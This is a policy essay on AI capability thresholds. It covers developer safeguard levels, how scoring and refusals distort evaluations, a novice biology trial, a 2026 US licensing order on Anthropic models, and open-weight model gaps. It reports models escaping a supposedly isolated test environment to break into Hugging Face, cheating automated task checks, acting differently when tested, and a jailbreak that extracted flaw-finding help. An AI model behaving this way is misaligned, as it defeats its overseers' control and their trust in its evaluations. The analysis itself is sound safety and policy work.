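If DeepSeek can train a leading model on Huawei chips, a ban on selling it Nvidia chips will not stop it, and better methods may also keep the model below a training-compute threshold. A capability threshold would still cover the model, however DeepSeek trained it. But such a threshold works only if someone measures the capability correctly and acts on the result, and if other developers don't offer the same capability without safeguards.

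### Levels and safeguards

A company that sets a capability threshold defines a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and commits to particular safeguards once a model has it. OpenAI has two such levels for cyberattacks, and Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. In simplified form they are:

| Level | Ability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful software flaws | Applied as a precaution to GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
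| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Anthropic, first level | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Reached |
| Anthropic, second level | Significantly helps to make new and far more destructive weapons of these kinds | Not reached, according to its September 2026 system card |

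To choose tests for the High level, OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that had done severe harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), all of them required the ability to find advanced flaws, carry out an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. OpenAI picked a benchmark for each ability, and GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to pass all three. OpenAI regards passing them as necessary but not sufficient for High ability, because the simulated networks had no defenders to notice and interrupt an attack. It applied the High-level safeguards anyway because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. These include training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and sending suspicious traffic to a weaker model (OpenAI, *Cyber Safety*).

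The evidence for Astra was stronger. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, but by 1 September it had concluded that Astra met it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system.

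OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that the model met the Critical level. A model at that level can be released if a condition is met, and OpenAI judged that it had met the condition. It had delayed parts of the model's development and limited the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tried to trick its models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The 8.5% that Astra did not refuse would still have had to get past separate monitoring software.

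Safeguards that begin at release can come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cyber test with reduced safeguards escaped an environment that the company believed was isolated and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that regulators concentrate on the terms of public release and pay too little attention to how developers contain their own models. OpenAI's Critical level does cover development. After the incident, the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back one large reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

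### How scoring changes the result

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Cheating here means passing a task's automatic check without doing the work as intended. If a rule covered models with time horizons of 40 hours or more, it would apply to GPT-5.6 Sol only if cheating counted as success.

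METR considered neither figure robust, and there is no obviously correct way to score attempts that involve cheating. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have done the task honestly if cheating had been impossible, so counting every such attempt as a failure can understate its ability. If the ability of concern is hacking, finding a flaw in the test software is some evidence of it.

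Refusals can also make a model seem less capable than it is. On one set of biology questions, OpenAI's models refused or gave deliberately limited answers between 0.1% and 30% of the time, depending on the model. OpenAI therefore counts these responses as correct when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is sensible for a safety test, since a user may find a way round the refusal.

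The number of attempts matters too. On the hardest hacking puzzles, OpenAI counts a puzzle as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 tries. A model that solves a puzzle 20% of the time will pass that test 93% of the time, because

1 − 0.8^12 = 0.93.

This suits an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed. An attacker who could be exposed by a single failure needs to succeed consistently, which OpenAI measures by the average success rate on another benchmark. OpenAI had decided that the model before GPT-5.3-Codex was not consistent enough for the High level. That model scored 87% on the consistency benchmark, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 problems and three attempts at each, the difference is about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI also considered other evidence, but this is a thin margin for deciding whether a model needs safeguards.

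Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which makes a reassuring result less reliable.

Companies have mostly dealt with these problems by applying safeguards when they cannot rule out a dangerous ability. This makes them less likely to release a dangerous model without safeguards, but it also makes the threshold depend in practice on how well tests can show that a model is safe. As models reach perfect scores on the available tests, developers will be able to rule out the ability in fewer of them. If harder tests don't arrive in time, the threshold will eventually cover almost every new model, much as the old MTOPS limits came to cover ordinary computers.

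### From answers to laboratory work

Most biology tests consist of written questions. On questions about mistakes in published laboratory procedures, GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's other models scored below the 42% median for scientists with doctorates. On questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, all of the models beat the expert median of 22.1%. OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in biology too. But neither set of questions shows whether a person with no training could follow the model's advice in a real laboratory.

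In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site and its partners tested whether AI models helped novices with biology laboratory tasks, and reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use the AI models of the time or a group that had the internet without them. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%), so there was no significant gain. On the task where AI seemed to help most, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

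The result suggests that practical skill was a bottleneck in 2025 and that good advice could not substitute for it. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about a quarter of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required roughly 320 people in each group.

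The models have also improved greatly since then, and no such trial of 2026 models is known. Newer models may be better at noticing a beginner's mistakes and explaining how to correct them, or the bottleneck may be something no written advice can remove.

The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory skills. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model had not reached the company's second level for chemical and biological weapons. The two findings are compatible because that level concerns new weapons far more destructive than known ones. But experts have to judge where that level begins, and outsiders can't check their judgement without access to the model without safeguards.

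If practical work remains a bottleneck, governments can also restrict other things an attacker needs, for example by requiring companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers. A threshold on models would then be one barrier among several, and an error in setting it would matter less.

### Who applies the threshold

OpenAI defines its own levels, chooses the tests, decides whether a model has passed them, and earns money from selling the model. In most of the controls described so far, a government sets the limit and a company tries to adapt to it, but here the company can change the limit itself.

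In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's abilities. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but the commitment is now weakest when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to skimp on safeguards.

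OpenAI's delays in August are evidence that a voluntary threshold can still burden a company. But the delays are hard to attribute to the threshold alone, because the break-in at Hugging Face had just exposed weaknesses in the company's own security. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would accept a six-month delay as readily as one of a few weeks.

The US government has begun to take part in these decisions. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give officials access to a new model up to 30 days before release (S&P Global, 2026). Ten days later, the government showed that it could also act without a developer's consent.

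### Licences for two named models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order applied worldwide, and even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the US. It was to last "until further notice" and carried criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg (2026).

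Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the requirement for both models.

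The legal basis was doubtful. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes an export-control expert who said the Commerce Department had never before used this power, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, although his order covered people from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The same objection later arose over rented chips. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the case was still pending when the requirement ended.

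The order took effect within hours, whereas BIS took 3 to 37 months to close the gaps in its chip rules. Lutnick had to deal with only one company, which ran the models as an online service and could turn them off. He also skipped several usual steps. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the order and that none needed to.

It is much less clear that the order kept a dangerous ability from anyone. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They had used it to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. The models tested included Kimi K2.7, a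 Chinese model that the United States could not withhold by requiring a licence.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. Kessler told the committee that the order rested on the government's own risk assessment, which the government has not published. Even if Anthropic is right about this jailbreak, officials may have worried that somebody would soon find a more serious one. Anthropic itself expected that people would eventually find methods that unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

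The order achieved more as pressure on a single developer. Within 18 days Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for testing. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the voluntary arrangement. In the same month, OpenAI agreed to a government request to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

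The order also gave foreign customers a reason to seek other suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski report a warning from France's president that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. They expect repeated cut-offs to speed up the search for alternatives, and compare the case to Europe's decision to pay for its own satellite navigation system because the US might withhold GPS. Nobody has yet measured how many customers Anthropic lost.

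Lutnick's order also sets no threshold, because it lists named models and gives no test that a model could pass or fail. Another developer could not tell from it whether its next model would need a licence. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical features that concern it and apply them to every developer. That would turn the order into a legal capability threshold, with all the measurement difficulties that the companies already face.

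### Open-weight models

Lutnick could cut off Fable 5 because people used it through computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. An open-weight model cannot be cut off this way, because anyone who has downloaded the trained parameters can run it on their own hardware and remove its safeguards. Barnett considers the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, since even the best open-weight models take up only about a terabyte and are easy to copy.

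The value of one company's safeguards depends on how far behind open-weight models are. Epoch AI put the gap at about four months overall in May 2026. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap stays the same, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-5.3-Codex should have appeared between June and September 2026, and one as good as Astra should appear between January and April 2027. Astra reached the Critical level about seven months after GPT-5.3-Codex was treated as High, so by the time the leading company reaches the next level, models at the previous level may already be available without safeguards.

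A gap measured in months can obscure large differences between tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski report detailed results from the British and American assessment of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3, which came closer to the leading models on partial progress than on the hardest outcomes. In one test, the models tried to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take an expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models. On ExploitBench, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20 of them.

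Ten attempts are too few to establish a success rate, and the simulated network was weakly defended. The American models ran without their normal safeguards, so the comparison understates what K3 adds for an ordinary criminal, who can use K3 freely but would have to get around the filters on a stronger American model. If K3's true success rate were one in ten and each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 22 attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

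The gap gives defenders who have the stronger models a head start in repairing flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic both give selected defenders access to abilities they withhold from the public, and OpenAI is reporting the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found to the software's maintainers. Distillation could shorten this head start. Cheaper training lets more developers, including some that may have no safety policy, produce a comparable open-weight model.

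Limits on chips do little to close this route, because using a model takes far fewer chips than training it. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at 4 bits each. They would fit in the memory of 18 H100s, though doing useful work would require a few more. Those chips have about one-fortieth of the computing power that a foreign data centre can supply to a Chinese company before the November 2026 rule requires a licence.
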